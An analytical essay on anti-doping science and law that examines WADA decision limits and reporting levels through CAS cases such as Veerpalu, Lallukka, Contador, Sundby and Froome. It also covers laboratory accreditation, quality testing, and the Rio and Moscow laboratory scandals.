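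Werner Pitsch, a statistician who testified for Sinkewitz, also criticised WADA for ignoring the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. At the time of Veerpalu's case, laboratories had reported 12 positives in more than 10,000 tests. If the test wrongly flags one clean athlete in 10,000, about one of those positives would be false, and if it wrongly flags five in 10,000, about five would be. Four of the 12 athletes had admitted using the drug and another had medical permission for it, and requiring a positive on both kits should also reduce the errors. Still, the example shows why it matters whether a limit achieves 99.99 per cent or only 99.95.

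Pitsch thought the evidence showed at most that Sinkewitz had "likely" doped, which would not meet the standard of comfortable satisfaction. But the predictive value is an average over all positive tests, and a ratio far above the limit is less likely to be a false positive than one just above it. The arbitrators were therefore right to consider the measured ratio as well as the positive result.

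The arbitrators' use of expert opinion was less convincing. An expert who calls a ratio abnormal must be comparing it with other ratios, and most of the experts' experience came from the same kind of testing data that WADA had used for its limits. Relying on the experts instead of the limits therefore added no independent source of knowledge, and outsiders could not criticise an expert's impression as they could a calculation. The arbitrators also said that criticism of WADA's statistics would help Sinkewitz only if it showed that the correct limits were above his ratios, which comes close to making him prove his innocence.

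Sinkewitz did offer a specific natural explanation, which was that he had ridden a 200-kilometre race the day before and slept badly. Saugy and his colleagues had studied cyclists and triathletes during a nine-stage race and found that neither exercise nor time of day significantly changed the ratios, which were all far below the limits. Their study was better evidence than a general impression because it tested the explanation directly.

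The arbitrators also treated an early version of the McGill study as scientific evidence about the range of ratios. Almost all the men in it had ratios below 1.5, and Sinkewitz's lowest was 2.34. The arbitrators banned him, and they set the ban at eight years because he had already served one for testosterone.

To explain why Veerpalu's case was different, the arbitrators called his result borderline. But their award swaps the 2010 limits, giving 1.68 for kit 1 and 1.81 for kit 2, and compares his kit 2 result of 2.00 with 1.81 instead of the 1.68 set by WADA's guidelines. He had exceeded the limit by 0.32, while the swapped figures suggest 0.19. His result was still closer to the limit than any of Sinkewitz's, but not by as much as the arbitrators thought.

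### Lallukka and a limit that changed during the case

Juha Lallukka, a Finnish cross-country skier, gave blood in September 2011. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Mr Juha Lallukka* (2014) records ratios of 3.74 on kit 1 and 2.82 on kit 2 in his A sample, and 3.44 and 2.65 in his B sample. These were among the highest ratios that any accredited laboratory had reported. Lallukka did not dispute the measurements.

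Lallukka asked the Finnish authorities to wait for the Veerpalu decision, and then relied on it. The Finnish anti-doping agency's disciplinary board acquitted him in June 2013, reasoning that a comparison with an unreliable limit proved nothing and that nobody had shown the correct limit to be lower than his ratios. A Finnish sports tribunal agreed in December. By then it had the McGill report, but it would not rely on a single study that other scientists had not yet examined.

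WADA appealed to CAS. In June 2014, a journal accepted the full study. Lallukka objected that WADA was applying new limits to an old test, which he considered a retroactive change in the law. The arbitrators followed the reasoning from Sinkewitz's case that the limits were evidence, and that a panel may use new evidence about an old event. Lallukka's ratios were well above both the old and new limits.

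Treating the limits as evidence meant they could be corrected during the case, but it also made Lallukka's outcome depend on how long the case took. Veerpalu's arbitrators had to decide before anyone had done the larger study, and Lallukka argued that a faster process would have acquitted him too. That may well be true, though much of the delay came from his own request to wait. The difference in timing helps explain why he felt that he and Veerpalu were treated differently, but it is not a strong reason to ignore better science.

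Lallukka suggested that some natural cause might explain his ratios, but he said he could not afford to investigate it. The court granted him legal aid for travel and the costs of a hearing, including the costs of experts, but he asked for a decision without a hearing. The court later refused his request for more aid. He did not comment on the new study, even after a reminder.

In August 2012 his ratio on kit 1 was 1.86, about half as high as in 2011. WADA presented this as a sign that the 2011 results were not normal for him. It is good evidence of a change, but 1.86 was itself slightly above the limit of 1.81. If he was clean that day, he was one of the rare men who would exceed the limit on that kit without doping. If he was not clean, the measurement is weak evidence of what was normal for him. The arbitrators noted that he had not explained the difference between the two years. They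 did not discuss the lower result also being above the limit, which might have deserved more attention.

In November 2014 the arbitrators banned him for two years, minus the 602 days he had already spent suspended. WADA had wanted up to four years, partly because he had contested the case despite what it considered overwhelming evidence, but the arbitrators refused to increase the ban. They also let him keep his results from the period when the Finnish decisions allowed him to compete.

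### The three athletes under both sets of limits

| | Kit 1, A / B | Kit 2, A / B | Outcome at CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits for men, 2010 | 1.81 | 1.68 | |
| Limits for men, 2014 | 1.81 | 1.87 | |
| Veerpalu | 2.62 / 2.73 | 3.07 / 2.00 | Acquitted |
| Sinkewitz | 2.45 / 3.16 | 2.43 / 2.34 | Eight-year ban |
| Lallukka | 3.74 / 3.44 | 2.82 / 2.65 | Two-year ban |

All 12 ratios exceeded both sets of limits. Veerpalu's ratio, 2.00 with rounding and 1.96 without, was above the revised limit of 1.87. If the larger study had existed when his case was heard, he would probably have lost.

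His acquittal also depended heavily on one measurement. His A sample gave 3.07 on kit 2, the highest figure in that column, while his B sample, from the same blood collection, gave 2.00. The Helsinki laboratory that tested Lallukka put its standard uncertainty on kit 2 at 0.16 near the limit. If Cologne's was similar, Veerpalu's 2.00 was less than one standard uncertainty above the 2014 limit. Under WADA's rule that all four ratios must exceed the limits, an athlete benefits from such a result even when the other three point clearly towards doping.

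### From guideline to rule

The reasoning in the Sinkewitz and Lallukka cases relied on the limits being recommendations. By 2015 WADA had moved the growth hormone test into a technical document, which laboratories must follow. In a notice reproduced in Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine*, WADA told every accredited laboratory to apply the 2019 edition immediately.

The World Anti-Doping Code also changed, and since 2021 it has treated a decision limit in a technical document as part of the offence of presence, which is nearly the opposite of what the arbitrators held in 2014. If an athlete's growth hormone ratio were below the limit, an anti-doping organisation would have to bring a different charge, such as use of the drug, and support it with other evidence.

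Laboratories still use both kits, with separate limits for each kit and for men and women, according to *Detection of the GH Analogue Redalsomatropin Alfa in Sports Drug Testing*. They also have a second test, which can detect use over a longer period by measuring two substances that the body produces in response to growth hormone. Its limits also come from a reference population. *Growth hormone doping detection* reports that WADA began tracking these substances in each athlete's biological passport in late 2023, as it already did with steroids. The number of growth hormone cases has remained low.

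An athlete would now find it harder to repeat Veerpalu's defence. Under the 2015 Code, panels presume that a decision limit is scientifically valid if WADA approved it after consulting scientists and it has been peer reviewed. Athletes can challenge the limit, but they must first notify WADA, which may join the case. The ski federation lost in 2013 because it could not explain how WADA had chosen the limit. Today the athlete would have to show what was wrong with the limit, using data that WADA and its laboratories hold.

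## Reporting levels changed after positive tests, 2010 to 2027

Unlike growth hormone, most banned drugs come only from outside the body, and the rule for those was zero tolerance, which in practice meant any amount the instruments could detect. As laboratories bought more sensitive instruments, they began to find amounts so small that an athlete might have picked them up from a meal, or from a medicine that was permitted when they last took it. WADA then had to choose which traces laboratories should report, and it usually chose after athletes had tested positive.

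### Contador's 50 picograms

Clenbuterol builds muscle and burns fat. Some farmers illegally give it to livestock to produce leaner meat, and people who eat the meat can ingest residue of the drug. Laboratories can detect it in urine at a few picograms (thousandths of a nanogram) per millilitre. Until 2019 no threshold applied, and according to *Dietary Supplement and Food Contaminations and Their Implications for Doping Controls*, even low concentrations led to sanctions.

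In 2009, WADA required laboratories to be able to detect clenbuterol at 2 nanograms per millilitre, but they were free to report lower concentrations. The Polish canoeist Adam Seroczynski tested positive at the Beijing Olympics with a concentration under 0.4 nanograms per millilitre. According to Nissen-Meyer and colleagues, his lawyers pointed out that another accredited laboratory could have reported the same urine as clean without breaking any rule.

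The Spanish cyclist Alberto Contador won the 2010 Tour de France. On the evening of 21 July, a rest day, he gave a sample in which the Cologne laboratory measured 50 picograms of clenbuterol per millilitre, one-fortieth of the concentration WADA required laboratories to be able to find. His samples from earlier in the race contained no clenbuterol. Samples from 22, 24 and 25 July contained 16, 7 and 17 picograms per millilitre. Contador blamed meat that a friend had brought from Spain.

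The world cycling federation (UCI) and WADA investigated for more than two months before they asked the Spanish federation to open a case. An examining judge there proposed a one-year ban, which Contador refused. A week later the federation's disciplinary committee acquitted him. It considered contaminated meat the most probable cause of the positive test, and accepted that he could not prove this because he had eaten the meat.

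The UCI and WADA appealed. Nobody disputed that Contador's urine contained clenbuterol, only how it got there. The two bodies suggested that it could have come from a contaminated supplement or from a transfusion of plasma from someone who had been taking the drug. CAS found the transfusion theory very unlikely, because it required a sophisticated scheme to use a donor careless enough to give blood within about a day of finishing a course of clenbuterol. The arbitrators also noted that neither body had been confident enough to charge Contador with a transfusion.

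The arbitrators thought contaminated meat equally unlikely. Spain had no known problem with clenbuterol in meat, as the Los Angeles Times' *Alberto Contador loses 2010 Tour de France title* (2012) reported from the ruling. The remaining explanation was a contaminated supplement. Contador had taken many supplements, and supplements had often caused positive tests in other athletes, including one for clenbuterol in the American swimmer Jessica Hardy. But Contador said he had taken none on the rest day. His teammates had used the same products without testing positive, and the manufacturers said they did not keep clenbuterol on their premises. The arbitrators replied that a single bad batch could still have reached him, just as spot checks on farms cannot guarantee that all meat is clean.

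In February 2012 CAS banned Contador for two years and stripped him of his Tour de France title. The ban was backdated and, according to Cycling Weekly's *Contador banned for two years after clenbuterol positive*, ended that August.

The arbitrators ranked three improbable explanations and settled on a contaminated supplement, though no one had identified the product. That meant Contador had probably not meant to dope. But he had to show how the drug got into his body before he could argue that he had been careful. He had blamed contaminated meat and denied the supplement explanation, so the arbitrators' conclusion did not help him.

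### The under-17 World Cup in Mexico

While Contador's appeal was pending, five players in Mexico's senior football team tested positive for clenbuterol. According to FTBL, four more positives followed at the under-17 World Cup, which Mexico hosted in June 2011. FIFA, football's world federation, then had the Cologne laboratory reanalyse every sample from the tournament with its most sensitive methods.

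*Adverse analytical findings with clenbuterol among U‐17 soccer players* (Thevis, Geyer and colleagues, 2013) reported that 109 of 208 urine samples contained clenbuterol, at between 1 and 1,556 picograms per millilitre. Only five of the 24 teams had no samples containing the drug, and at least one of those five was on a strict meat-free diet. Investigators also collected 47 meat samples from the team hotels and found clenbuterol in 14. FIFA's medical officer, Jiri Dvorak, called it "a problem of public health" (Fox Sports, *Clenbuterol found in most U17 WCup players*, 2011). FIFA sanctioned nobody. In October WADA dropped its appeal against the decision to clear the five senior players because it found the evidence from the youth tournament compelling, according to Meat+Poultry.

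The highest reading, 31 times Contador's, came from a tournament where half the samples were positive and the meat was tested. A teenager with the same reading, tested alone a month later at home in Europe, would have had a much harder time explaining it.

A low reading does not show that the athlete is innocent, either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a course of clenbuterol leaves 6,400 picograms per millilitre in the urine and that the concentration halves every day. After seven days it is 50, the concentration found in Contador's sample. A contaminated steak eaten a few hours before the test could produce the same reading. Earlier samples help distinguish the two, because a doper's reading should have been higher the week before. Contador's samples from earlier in the race were clean, so to argue that he had doped on purpose, the UCI and WADA needed an explanation such as a transfusion.

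### Atypical first

In November 2011, WADA warned athletes travelling to China and Mexico to eat only in restaurants that their federation or the event organiser had approved (WADA's *Athletes must show caution due to contaminated meat* (2011)). It also stopped treating cases as doping if athletes who came from an affected country or had recently visited one could show that they had eaten contaminated meat, according to SwimSwam's *WADA Responds to New York Times Report*.

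Under the Code, laboratories could not report clenbuterol as an atypical finding, because that label was only for substances the body might produce itself. WADA acknowledged in its *Stakeholder Notice regarding meat contamination* (2019) that, on a strict reading, an organisation had to charge the athlete once the B sample confirmed the A sample. For about eight years, athletes who had eaten contaminated meat therefore depended on officials being willing to read the Code less strictly.

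WADA amended the Code from 1 June 2019 so that laboratories reported clenbuterol below 5 nanograms per millilitre as an atypical finding. The anti-doping organisation then had to ask whether the athlete had recently been in Mexico, China or Guatemala, and what meat they had eaten there, when, where and how much. It compared the answers with what scientists know about how the body excretes clenbuterol, and looked at other recent samples in case the trace was left over from a larger dose. If the meat explained the finding, there was no violation and the athlete kept their results.

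In 2021 WADA applied the same approach to ractopamine, zeranol and zilpaterol, three other drugs given to livestock. It also began treating a reading of exactly 5 nanograms as atypical, Sport Resolutions reported. In *Meat Contamination* (2025), the International Testing Agency, which runs testing for many federations, still gave athletes the same figure and the same three countries.

Five nanograms is a generous figure, three times the highest reading from the under-17 World Cup. In one experiment, volunteers who ate meat from treated calves reached at most 0.85 nanograms. WADA can set the figure this high because a reading below it does not by itself clear an athlete. Sports Integrity Initiative (2021) pointed out that the 2021 guidance sets no minimum level for recording a trace. Contador's reading was one-hundredth of the 5-nanogram figure, so a laboratory would now report it as atypical.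 But he had eaten Spanish meat in France, and under the steps in the 2019 notice he would probably still have faced a charge.

### Meldonium

Clenbuterol was already banned when it entered the athletes' bodies, but meldonium, a Latvian heart drug popular with athletes in Eastern Europe, was legal until WADA banned it from 1 January 2016. WADA had monitored its use for a year, but scientists had published little about how long it stays in urine. Most of a dose leaves the blood quickly, but small amounts keep leaking out of the tissues for weeks or months. An athlete who stopped taking it in December, before the ban, could therefore test positive in February.

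By mid-April there had been more than 170 positive tests, including the tennis player Maria Sharapova's. On 11 April WADA sent anti-doping organisations a notice on how to handle cases based on the drug's concentration and the sample's date. Cases above 15 micrograms per millilitre should go ahead. A concentration below 1 microgram per millilitre in a sample taken before 1 March could have come from use in 2015, and the organisation could find the athlete not at fault. For results in between, organisations could put the case on hold while scientists finished studying how people excrete the drug. WADA revised the notice on 30 June, once it had some of the results, and accepted that low concentrations could come from legal use even in samples taken after 1 March.

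The date of the sample matters as much as the concentration. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the concentration halves every two weeks in the slow phase. A reading of 0.9 micrograms in mid-February then implies about 7 on New Year's Day, which is plausible for someone who took the drug regularly until December. The same reading in mid-June implies more than 3,600, which is absurd. But the February reading also fits a dose taken in the first week of January, when the drug was already banned. Under the notice, athletes who had taken such a dose also got the benefit of the doubt. WADA could probably not have avoided this without punishing people who had stopped in time.

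The effect on pending cases was large. The swimming federation lifted the suspension of the Russian swimmer Yuliya Efimova in May, and she won two silver medals at the Rio Olympics that summer. Sharapova did not benefit, because she had admitted taking the drug in January. She said she had not noticed the change to the list. An appeal reduced her two-year ban to 15 months.

Laboratories still reported meldonium, and its presence was still a violation. WADA changed what organisations could infer about fault, months after they had suspended the athletes. It has since given meldonium its own reporting level.

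### Salbutamol: Sundby and Froome

The asthma drug salbutamol already had a decision limit of 1,200 nanograms per millilitre of urine. Athletes could inhale up to 1,600 micrograms a day without special permission. An athlete over the limit could still avoid a violation by proving that a permitted inhaled dose had produced the result, so someone had to judge the explanation as well as check the concentration.

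Martin Johnsrud Sundby, a Norwegian cross-country skier, had about 1,350 nanograms of salbutamol in each of two samples, from December 2014 and January 2015. He had put 15,000 micrograms of the drug in a day into a nebuliser, a machine that turns liquid medicine into mist. He argued that most of the mist never reaches the lungs, so the dose he inhaled was within the limit. The International Ski Federation's doping panel cleared him in September 2015, and WADA appealed.

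CAS (2016) overturned the acquittal. The arbitrators held that the permitted dose meant the "labelled" dose, the amount on the packaging, and that an athlete needed an exemption to put more than that into a nebuliser. They accepted that the skier had a medical reason for taking the drug and was only lightly at fault, so they banned him for two months. They also annulled his results from the two race days because the ski federation's rules required it.

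The decision depended mainly on how the arbitrators counted the dose, and little on Sundby's urine. They counted the labelled dose, which put him far over the limit regardless of how much of the drug his kidneys had excreted. Their reading of the rule is sensible because officials can check a label but not how much mist an athlete swallowed or breathed out. But Sundby's reading wasn't unreasonable before they ruled, which is presumably why they were lenient.

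Chris Froome, a British cyclist who had won the Tour de France four times, had 2,000 nanograms of salbutamol per millilitre in a sample from 7 September 2017, during the Vuelta a España. He said he had stayed within the permitted dose and had taken more puffs of his inhaler than usual because his asthma was bad.

Riders in a long race are often dehydrated, and the same amount of drug in less urine gives a higher concentration. Laboratories can allow for this by measuring specific gravity, the density of urine compared with water. The correction scales the result to a standard density of 1.020:

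corrected concentration = measured concentration × 0.020 / (specific gravity − 1)

At a specific gravity of 1.028, for example, 2,000 nanograms becomes 1,429, the corrected figure newspapers reported for Froome. That is much closer to the limit of 1,200, but still above it. WADA added this kind of correction to its salbutamol rules only in March 2018, while Froome's case was open and after Sundby's samples had been tested.

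The scientific dispute was about whether permitted doses of salbutamol can push people over the limit even after correction. The amount in urine depends on when the athlete last used the inhaler and last emptied the bladder, and it varies between people and in the same person from day to day. Dutch pharmacologists published simulations in 2018 in which some people on permitted doses exceeded the limit. WADA defended the limit, saying it was well supported by published studies. Both could be right if such results are rare among athletes in general but much more common among sick, dehydrated cyclists who have just taken several puffs.

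Athletes usually tried to prove that a result came from a permitted dose through a controlled study, in which they took that dose under supervision and gave urine samples. In Froome's case, WADA accepted that no such study could reproduce the third week of a grand tour, when he was ill and had increased his dose over several days, and that his excretion of the drug varied a good deal. WADA told the UCI that his result was not inconsistent with a permitted dose, and the UCI closed the case on 2 July 2018 without a panel hearing it.

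Froome's result was higher than Sundby's even after correction, yet he kept his title. The difference is defensible, because Sundby had clearly put more than the labelled dose into his nebuliser and nobody showed that Froome had exceeded his. But CAS published a reasoned award about Sundby, while the UCI and WADA gave only brief statements about Froome. An asthmatic rider could learn very little from those statements about what would count as a good explanation next time.

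### Minimum reporting levels

*The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances* (Duffy, Henderson and O'Brien, 2023) traces how minimum reporting levels grew out of the concentrations WADA used to check laboratories' equipment. A 2004 WADA document set concentrations that every laboratory had to be able to detect, but laboratories could also report smaller amounts. In 2009 WADA recommended that laboratories not report drugs banned only in competition below a tenth of those concentrations, and in 2013 it raised the fraction to a half. It defined the term "minimum reporting level" in the 2021 Code and listed the levels in a technical document the next year. By 2023, more than 30 individual substances and some whole classes had one.

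Laboratories measure these substances less exactly than salbutamol. They compare the athlete's urine with a single reference sample that contains the substance at 120 per cent of the reporting level, and report a positive only if the athlete's signal is stronger. If the level is 20 nanograms, the reference contains 24, and an athlete with 22 tests negative. Since 2022 laboratories have also corrected for urine with a specific gravity above 1.018, which is more concentrated, according to ONAD Monaco's *WADA publishes four 2022 technical documents for laboratories*.

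WADA often adds reporting levels through technical letters, short instructions that normally take effect at once. A 2021 letter covers six diuretics, drugs that increase urination, because they sometimes contaminate ordinary medicines at the factory. Sports Integrity Initiative's *WADA publishes revised Technical Documents and new Technical Letters* (2021) lists them. Choosing a level for diuretics is hard because dopers use them to dilute their urine and hide other drugs. Ideally the level is higher than a contaminated pill would produce and lower than the amount that hides another drug, but those two ranges may sometimes overlap.

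The latest letter, TL26, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers clomifene, a fertility drug that some athletes take to raise their testosterone. Farmers may also give it to hens to increase egg production, and residues can end up in the eggs and meat. WADA (2025) set a reporting level for clomifene itself but not for the substances the body breaks it down into.

Other substances still have no reporting level. The Australian swimmer Shayna Jack tested positive in 2019 for ligandrol, an unapproved muscle-building drug, in an amount that an expert called "pharmacologically irrelevant". She spent heavily looking for the source but never found it. CAS accepted that she had not doped intentionally, and she served a two-year ban. Duffy and colleagues argue that WADA should review the whole prohibited list and decide in advance which drugs need a level, instead of waiting for cases like hers. They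 also want WADA to give reasons for changes such as raising the cannabis threshold from 15 to 150 nanograms in 2013, and found that it had explained few changes of this kind.

Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that WADA has a reason to be cautious about raising reporting levels. Someone who takes very small doses, or whose last dose was some time ago, can have the same trace of a drug as someone who touched a contaminated surface in a gym. If a drug's concentration halves every day, each doubling of the reporting level shortens the period in which a test can catch a doper by one day. WADA could probably lose a few days of detection for ligandrol, which laboratories can detect for up to three weeks, but any useful reporting level might make the test pointless for a drug that disappears overnight.

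### Which limit applies to an old sample

WADA revises these limits often, so a limit may change between the day an athlete gives a sample and the day a laboratory reports it. Under the laboratory standard that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a higher limit, which helps athletes, applies as soon as WADA publishes it, as do stricter criteria for reading a gel. A lower limit does not apply to samples collected before its start date.

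Suppose the reporting level for a drug is 10 nanograms, and in December WADA publishes a document that lowers it to 5 from 1 March. A runner whose February sample contains 8 nanograms tests negative, even if the laboratory analyses it in April. The laboratory records the details in a comment. If the document had instead raised the level to 15 from 1 March, a runner with 12 nanograms in a sample still being analysed in December would test negative straight away. WADA can skip the usual consultation when it revises a document urgently to prevent harm to athletes.

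WADA is less generous to athletes when laboratory procedures change. An athlete cannot use a laboratory's breach of a rule as a defence if WADA has abolished the rule by the time of the hearing, even if it was in force when the laboratory tested the sample. Under this provision, Landaluce would have lost his argument if WADA had dropped the different-analyst rule before his hearing.

The timing rule also covers only changes that WADA writes down. For a drug without a reporting level, a laboratory that buys a better instrument can find traces it would have missed the year before, and the rule does not prevent it from reporting them, even in an old frozen sample.

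The rule also would not have solved the meldonium problem, because it protects athletes based on when they gave the sample, not when they took the drug. If WADA lowers the reporting level for a slow-clearing medicine on 1 March, an athlete who took it in February can test positive in March for a trace that would have gone unreported before the change.

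## Who certifies the laboratories, 2013 to 2027

WADA's limits are only useful if laboratories measure accurately and report what they find. WADA accredits the laboratories, and its record is mixed. Between 2013 and 2016 it withdrew accreditation from the laboratory in Rio de Janeiro, accredited a successor, then suspended the successor and reinstated it just before the Olympics. For most of the same period, the Moscow laboratory kept its accreditation while hiding hundreds of positive results.

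### Getting accredited

A laboratory needs two approvals. One is the general ISO/IEC 17025 certificate, which an accreditation body separate from WADA issues after checking the laboratory's methods, equipment, staff and records. The other comes from WADA and can take up to six years.

Under the 2027 laboratory standard, WADA normally considers only applicants from countries whose anti-doping programme complies with the Code. Sports bodies must promise the applicant at least 3,000 samples a year, because analysts who see too few samples get out of practice. WADA's executive committee can still refuse an applicant if it thinks the region doesn't need another laboratory.

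The applicant first becomes a "candidate". It finds an accredited laboratory to mentor it, analyses at least 10 test samples and is inspected. In the "probationary" phase, it analyses at least 15 more over about a year and obtains the ISO certificate. It then takes a final test of at least 15 samples, with results due within seven days, to show whether it can handle many samples at once. An advisory group of laboratory experts recommends accreditation, and the executive committee decides. For its first year, the new laboratory needs a second opinion from another laboratory before it reports any adverse or atypical finding.

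### What test samples can show

Accredited laboratories go on receiving test samples every year, and only WADA knows what is in them, according to AIMS, an alliance of sports federations. Meija and Barroso (2023), in *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework*, describe three kinds:

| Kind | Samples a year | What the laboratory knows |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 15 | That it is a test, but not what the sample contains |
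| Double-blind | 5 | Nothing, because the sample looks like an athlete's |
| Educational | 2 or 3 | Varies, since the purpose is training or collecting data |

The double-blind samples are the most informative. A laboratory that recognises a test can give it to its best analyst and check the result twice. Anti-doping organisations deliver the double-blind samples along with real ones to prevent this.

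Each laboratory receives only five double-blind samples a year, or about 150 across the roughly 30 laboratories that take part. WADA's *2022 Anti-Doping Testing Figures* lists 256,769 samples analysed in 2022, about 1,700 for every double-blind one.

If the laboratories got all 150 right, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that their overall error rate was below about 2 per cent. If they also got all 450 blind samples right, and treated them like any others, the limit would fall to 0.5 per cent, which would still allow almost 1,300 wrong results a year. For a single laboratory with 20 correct results, the upper limit is 14 per cent. Test samples can therefore expose a bad laboratory, but they cannot show whether a good one makes a mistake once in 1,000 samples or once in 10,000.

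WADA does not appear to publish how often laboratories report false positives or false negatives on these samples. The closest published figure is for measurement accuracy. In one round in 2023, laboratories reported 1,350 quantitative results, and WADA scored none of them as 3 or more standard deviations from the expected value.

About four results should have been that far out by chance if the unit had matched the real scatter between laboratories and errors had followed a bell curve. Meija and Barroso took the absence of any as a sign that the scoring was lenient. WADA had been using the largest measurement uncertainty it allows instead of the variation it observes.

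*New statistical framework for interlaboratory evaluation of anti-doping testing results by WADA* (Meija, Possolo and colleagues, 2024) describes a new method that separates random error from a laboratory's consistent tendency to read high or low. In an example using one steroid, the method found significant bias at four laboratories, only two of which the older analysis had flagged. A small bias matters when an athlete's result is close to a decision limit. But neither method measures how often a laboratory swaps two vials or misidentifies a compound.

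In 2013, the chemist Klass Faber said in The Analytical Scientist that nobody knew the error rates of doping tests. Nissen-Meyer and colleagues later made a similar point. WADA had a target error rate for its growth hormone test, but the target excluded blunders. Another chemist, Peter Kootstra, complained that the whole system was closed.

Laboratory certification will stay fairly closed in 2027. Outsiders challenging a finding cannot demand the laboratory's results on the samples used to test it, unless the laboratory used a method outside its ISO certificate. WADA's reason is that it already monitors those results. An athlete therefore learns that the laboratory passed, but not its score. WADA could publish combined error rates without naming any laboratory, and it is hard to see who that would harm.

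Laboratories have also complained. In comments on a draft of the standard collected by WADA (2019), their association asked for fundamental changes to the sections on test samples and performance evaluation.

### Points, restrictions and suspensions

WADA gives laboratories penalty points for poor performance on test samples and in routine work. A laboratory that reaches the maximum faces a restriction or suspension. A restriction stops one specialised method while other work continues. If the fault affects the standard tests that every sample undergoes, WADA normally suspends the whole laboratory.

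False results can also lead to suspension, regardless of a laboratory's points total. Under the 2027 standard, two false positives or three false negatives on test samples within 12 months are enough. When WADA includes routine samples, the thresholds rise to three and four. WADA counts errors separately only if they have unrelated causes, so ten false positives from one contaminated reference solution would count once. A laboratory can also be suspended for reasons that have little to do with the accuracy of individual results, such as testing fewer than 3,000 samples or doing too little research.

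The expert group recommends a restriction or suspension, and the chair of the executive committee decides. Only the full executive committee can order revocation, the permanent loss of accreditation. In many cases the laboratory can first argue its case before a three-member disciplinary committee, but WADA's director general appoints the members and they can only make a recommendation. The first decision-maker outside WADA is the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

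A suspension lasts up to six months at first and normally no more than a year in total. The laboratory sends its unfinished samples elsewhere at its own expense. After a revocation, it has to apply again as a newcomer, although WADA may speed up the process in exceptional circumstances.

### Rio and Mexico City

In 2012 WADA stopped the Rio laboratory from using the isotope test for testosterone, after a false positive for the beach volleyball player Pedro Solberg. In August 2013 WADA announced that it was revoking the laboratory's accreditation because the laboratory had repeatedly fallen short of the standard. When Brazil hosted the football World Cup the following summer, FIFA had to fly the players' samples to Lausanne.

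Brazil built and equipped a new laboratory, which WADA accredited in May 2015. WADA suspended it on 22 June 2016, six weeks before the Olympics opened, and reinstated it on 20 July. WADA said the laboratory had not met the laboratory standard but did not explain the fault publicly.

Sports Integrity Initiative suggested that low sample numbers might be a clue, because WADA closely watches laboratories that test few samples. Low numbers may have drawn WADA's attention, but the fault itself seems more likely to have been technical, since the laboratory could not have tested thousands more samples in four weeks.

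The alternative to reinstating the laboratory was to send thousands of Olympic samples abroad, so everyone involved had a strong reason to want it open. The reinstatement may still have been sound, but without a published account of the fault and the repair, outsiders cannot tell how much that incentive affected the decision.

A laboratory's mistake can harm an athlete far more than it harms the laboratory. The Mexican fencer Paola Pliego missed the Rio Games after the Mexico City laboratory reported a stimulant in her urine, but the Cologne laboratory later found none. WADA suspended the Mexico City laboratory, and the Sports Integrity Initiative understood that Pliego's false positive was the reason.

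### The 2027 change

Under the 2021 standard, the expert group immediately recommended a provisional suspension or restriction when a laboratory reported a false adverse finding that had consequences for an athlete. Under the new procedure, described in WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, the laboratory must immediately stop the affected analyses, tell its customers and correct the fault within a reasonable time. The expert group recommends a suspension or restriction only if the laboratory fails to do so.

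If the laboratory fixes the problem, WADA may send it extra test samples or inspect the laboratory before the work resumes, but it doesn't have to. WADA may also choose whether to tell the public.

The guide gives no reason for the change, but there are several good ones. A fault in one method need not affect the others, and suspending a whole laboratory delays results for innocent athletes as well as guilty ones. The laboratory also has to stop at once, without waiting for a committee chair. And a director who expects to be allowed to repair a fault, rather than face immediate suspension, has less to lose by admitting it and less reason to defend a doubtful result. This last reason is probably the strongest, because the laboratory often has the best information about what went wrong.

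The main objection is that the laboratory is the first to judge which analyses are affected, and a laboratory that has just made a serious mistake may not be the best judge of how far it extends. A mislabelled vial, for example, might result from one tired analyst or from a weak labelling procedure that affects every test in the building.

When a laboratory reports a false positive during a major event, WADA requires it to reanalyse all the samples it has already reported as positive using the same procedure, and to present the results within 48 hours. The article on ordinary testing does not require this, although WADA leaves the details of corrective action to a separate technical document. An athlete already serving a ban based on the same faulty method needs that recheck as much as an athlete at a major event does.

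An athlete with an adverse finding for a steroid is normally suspended immediately, whereas a laboratory that wrongly reports such a finding can avoid suspension by correcting its procedure. The cases differ somewhat because the laboratory must stop the suspect analysis and its accreditation exists to serve other people. Still, an athlete who missed an Olympics while suspended might find the difference in treatment hard to accept.

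The new standard also appears inconsistent, because another article still lists a false positive with consequences for an athlete among the errors for which the expert group "shall recommend" a restriction or suspension. The more specific procedure presumably takes priority, but WADA could have made this clearer. WADA's commentary is much firmer on repeated false positives with consequences for athletes, which "shall lead to" revocation even if they have the same cause.

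The duty to stop testing depends on someone accepting that the finding was false. WADA's lawyers denied that anyone had accepted Peter Bol's result as a false positive, and on that view the duty would never have arisen.

### Moscow

The Moscow laboratory's problem was dishonesty. In 2013 WADA doubted the reliability of its results and threatened to suspend it for six months. The laboratory promised to improve its quality controls, kept its accreditation and ran the testing at the Sochi Winter Olympics in February 2014.

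In December 2014 German television broadcast Russian whistleblowers' accusations of organised doping. WADA told the Moscow laboratory to keep its stored samples, but the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, had 1,417 of them destroyed shortly before WADA's inspectors arrived. A WADA commission reported the destruction in November 2015. WADA suspended the laboratory the next day and revoked its accreditation in April 2016. Rodchenkov had by then moved to the United States, where he described the doping scheme to the New York Times.

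WADA appointed the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren to investigate. His first report, in July 2016, explained how the laboratory hid positive results. When a screening test found a drug, the laboratory told the sports ministry. An official there learned who the athlete was and replied "save" or "quarantine". If the answer was "save", the laboratory reported the sample as negative. McLaren found at least 312 such results between 2011 and 2015.

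His second report, in December 2016, said that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had been involved in or benefited from the concealment. The figure was not a count of proven violations. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 Russians of doping offences at Sochi because the evidence against each of them was insufficient.

At Sochi, foreign scientists worked in the laboratory and would have noticed if results had disappeared, so the Russians replaced the urine before anyone analysed it. At night, staff passed bottles through a hole in the wall to the next room. Officers of the Russian security service had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof caps. The conspirators refilled the bottles with clean urine the athletes had provided months earlier, and added salt or water to match the density on the doping form. Experts later found scratches inside caps,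 and samples with salt levels that no human body could produce. Two samples from women's ice hockey players contained male DNA.

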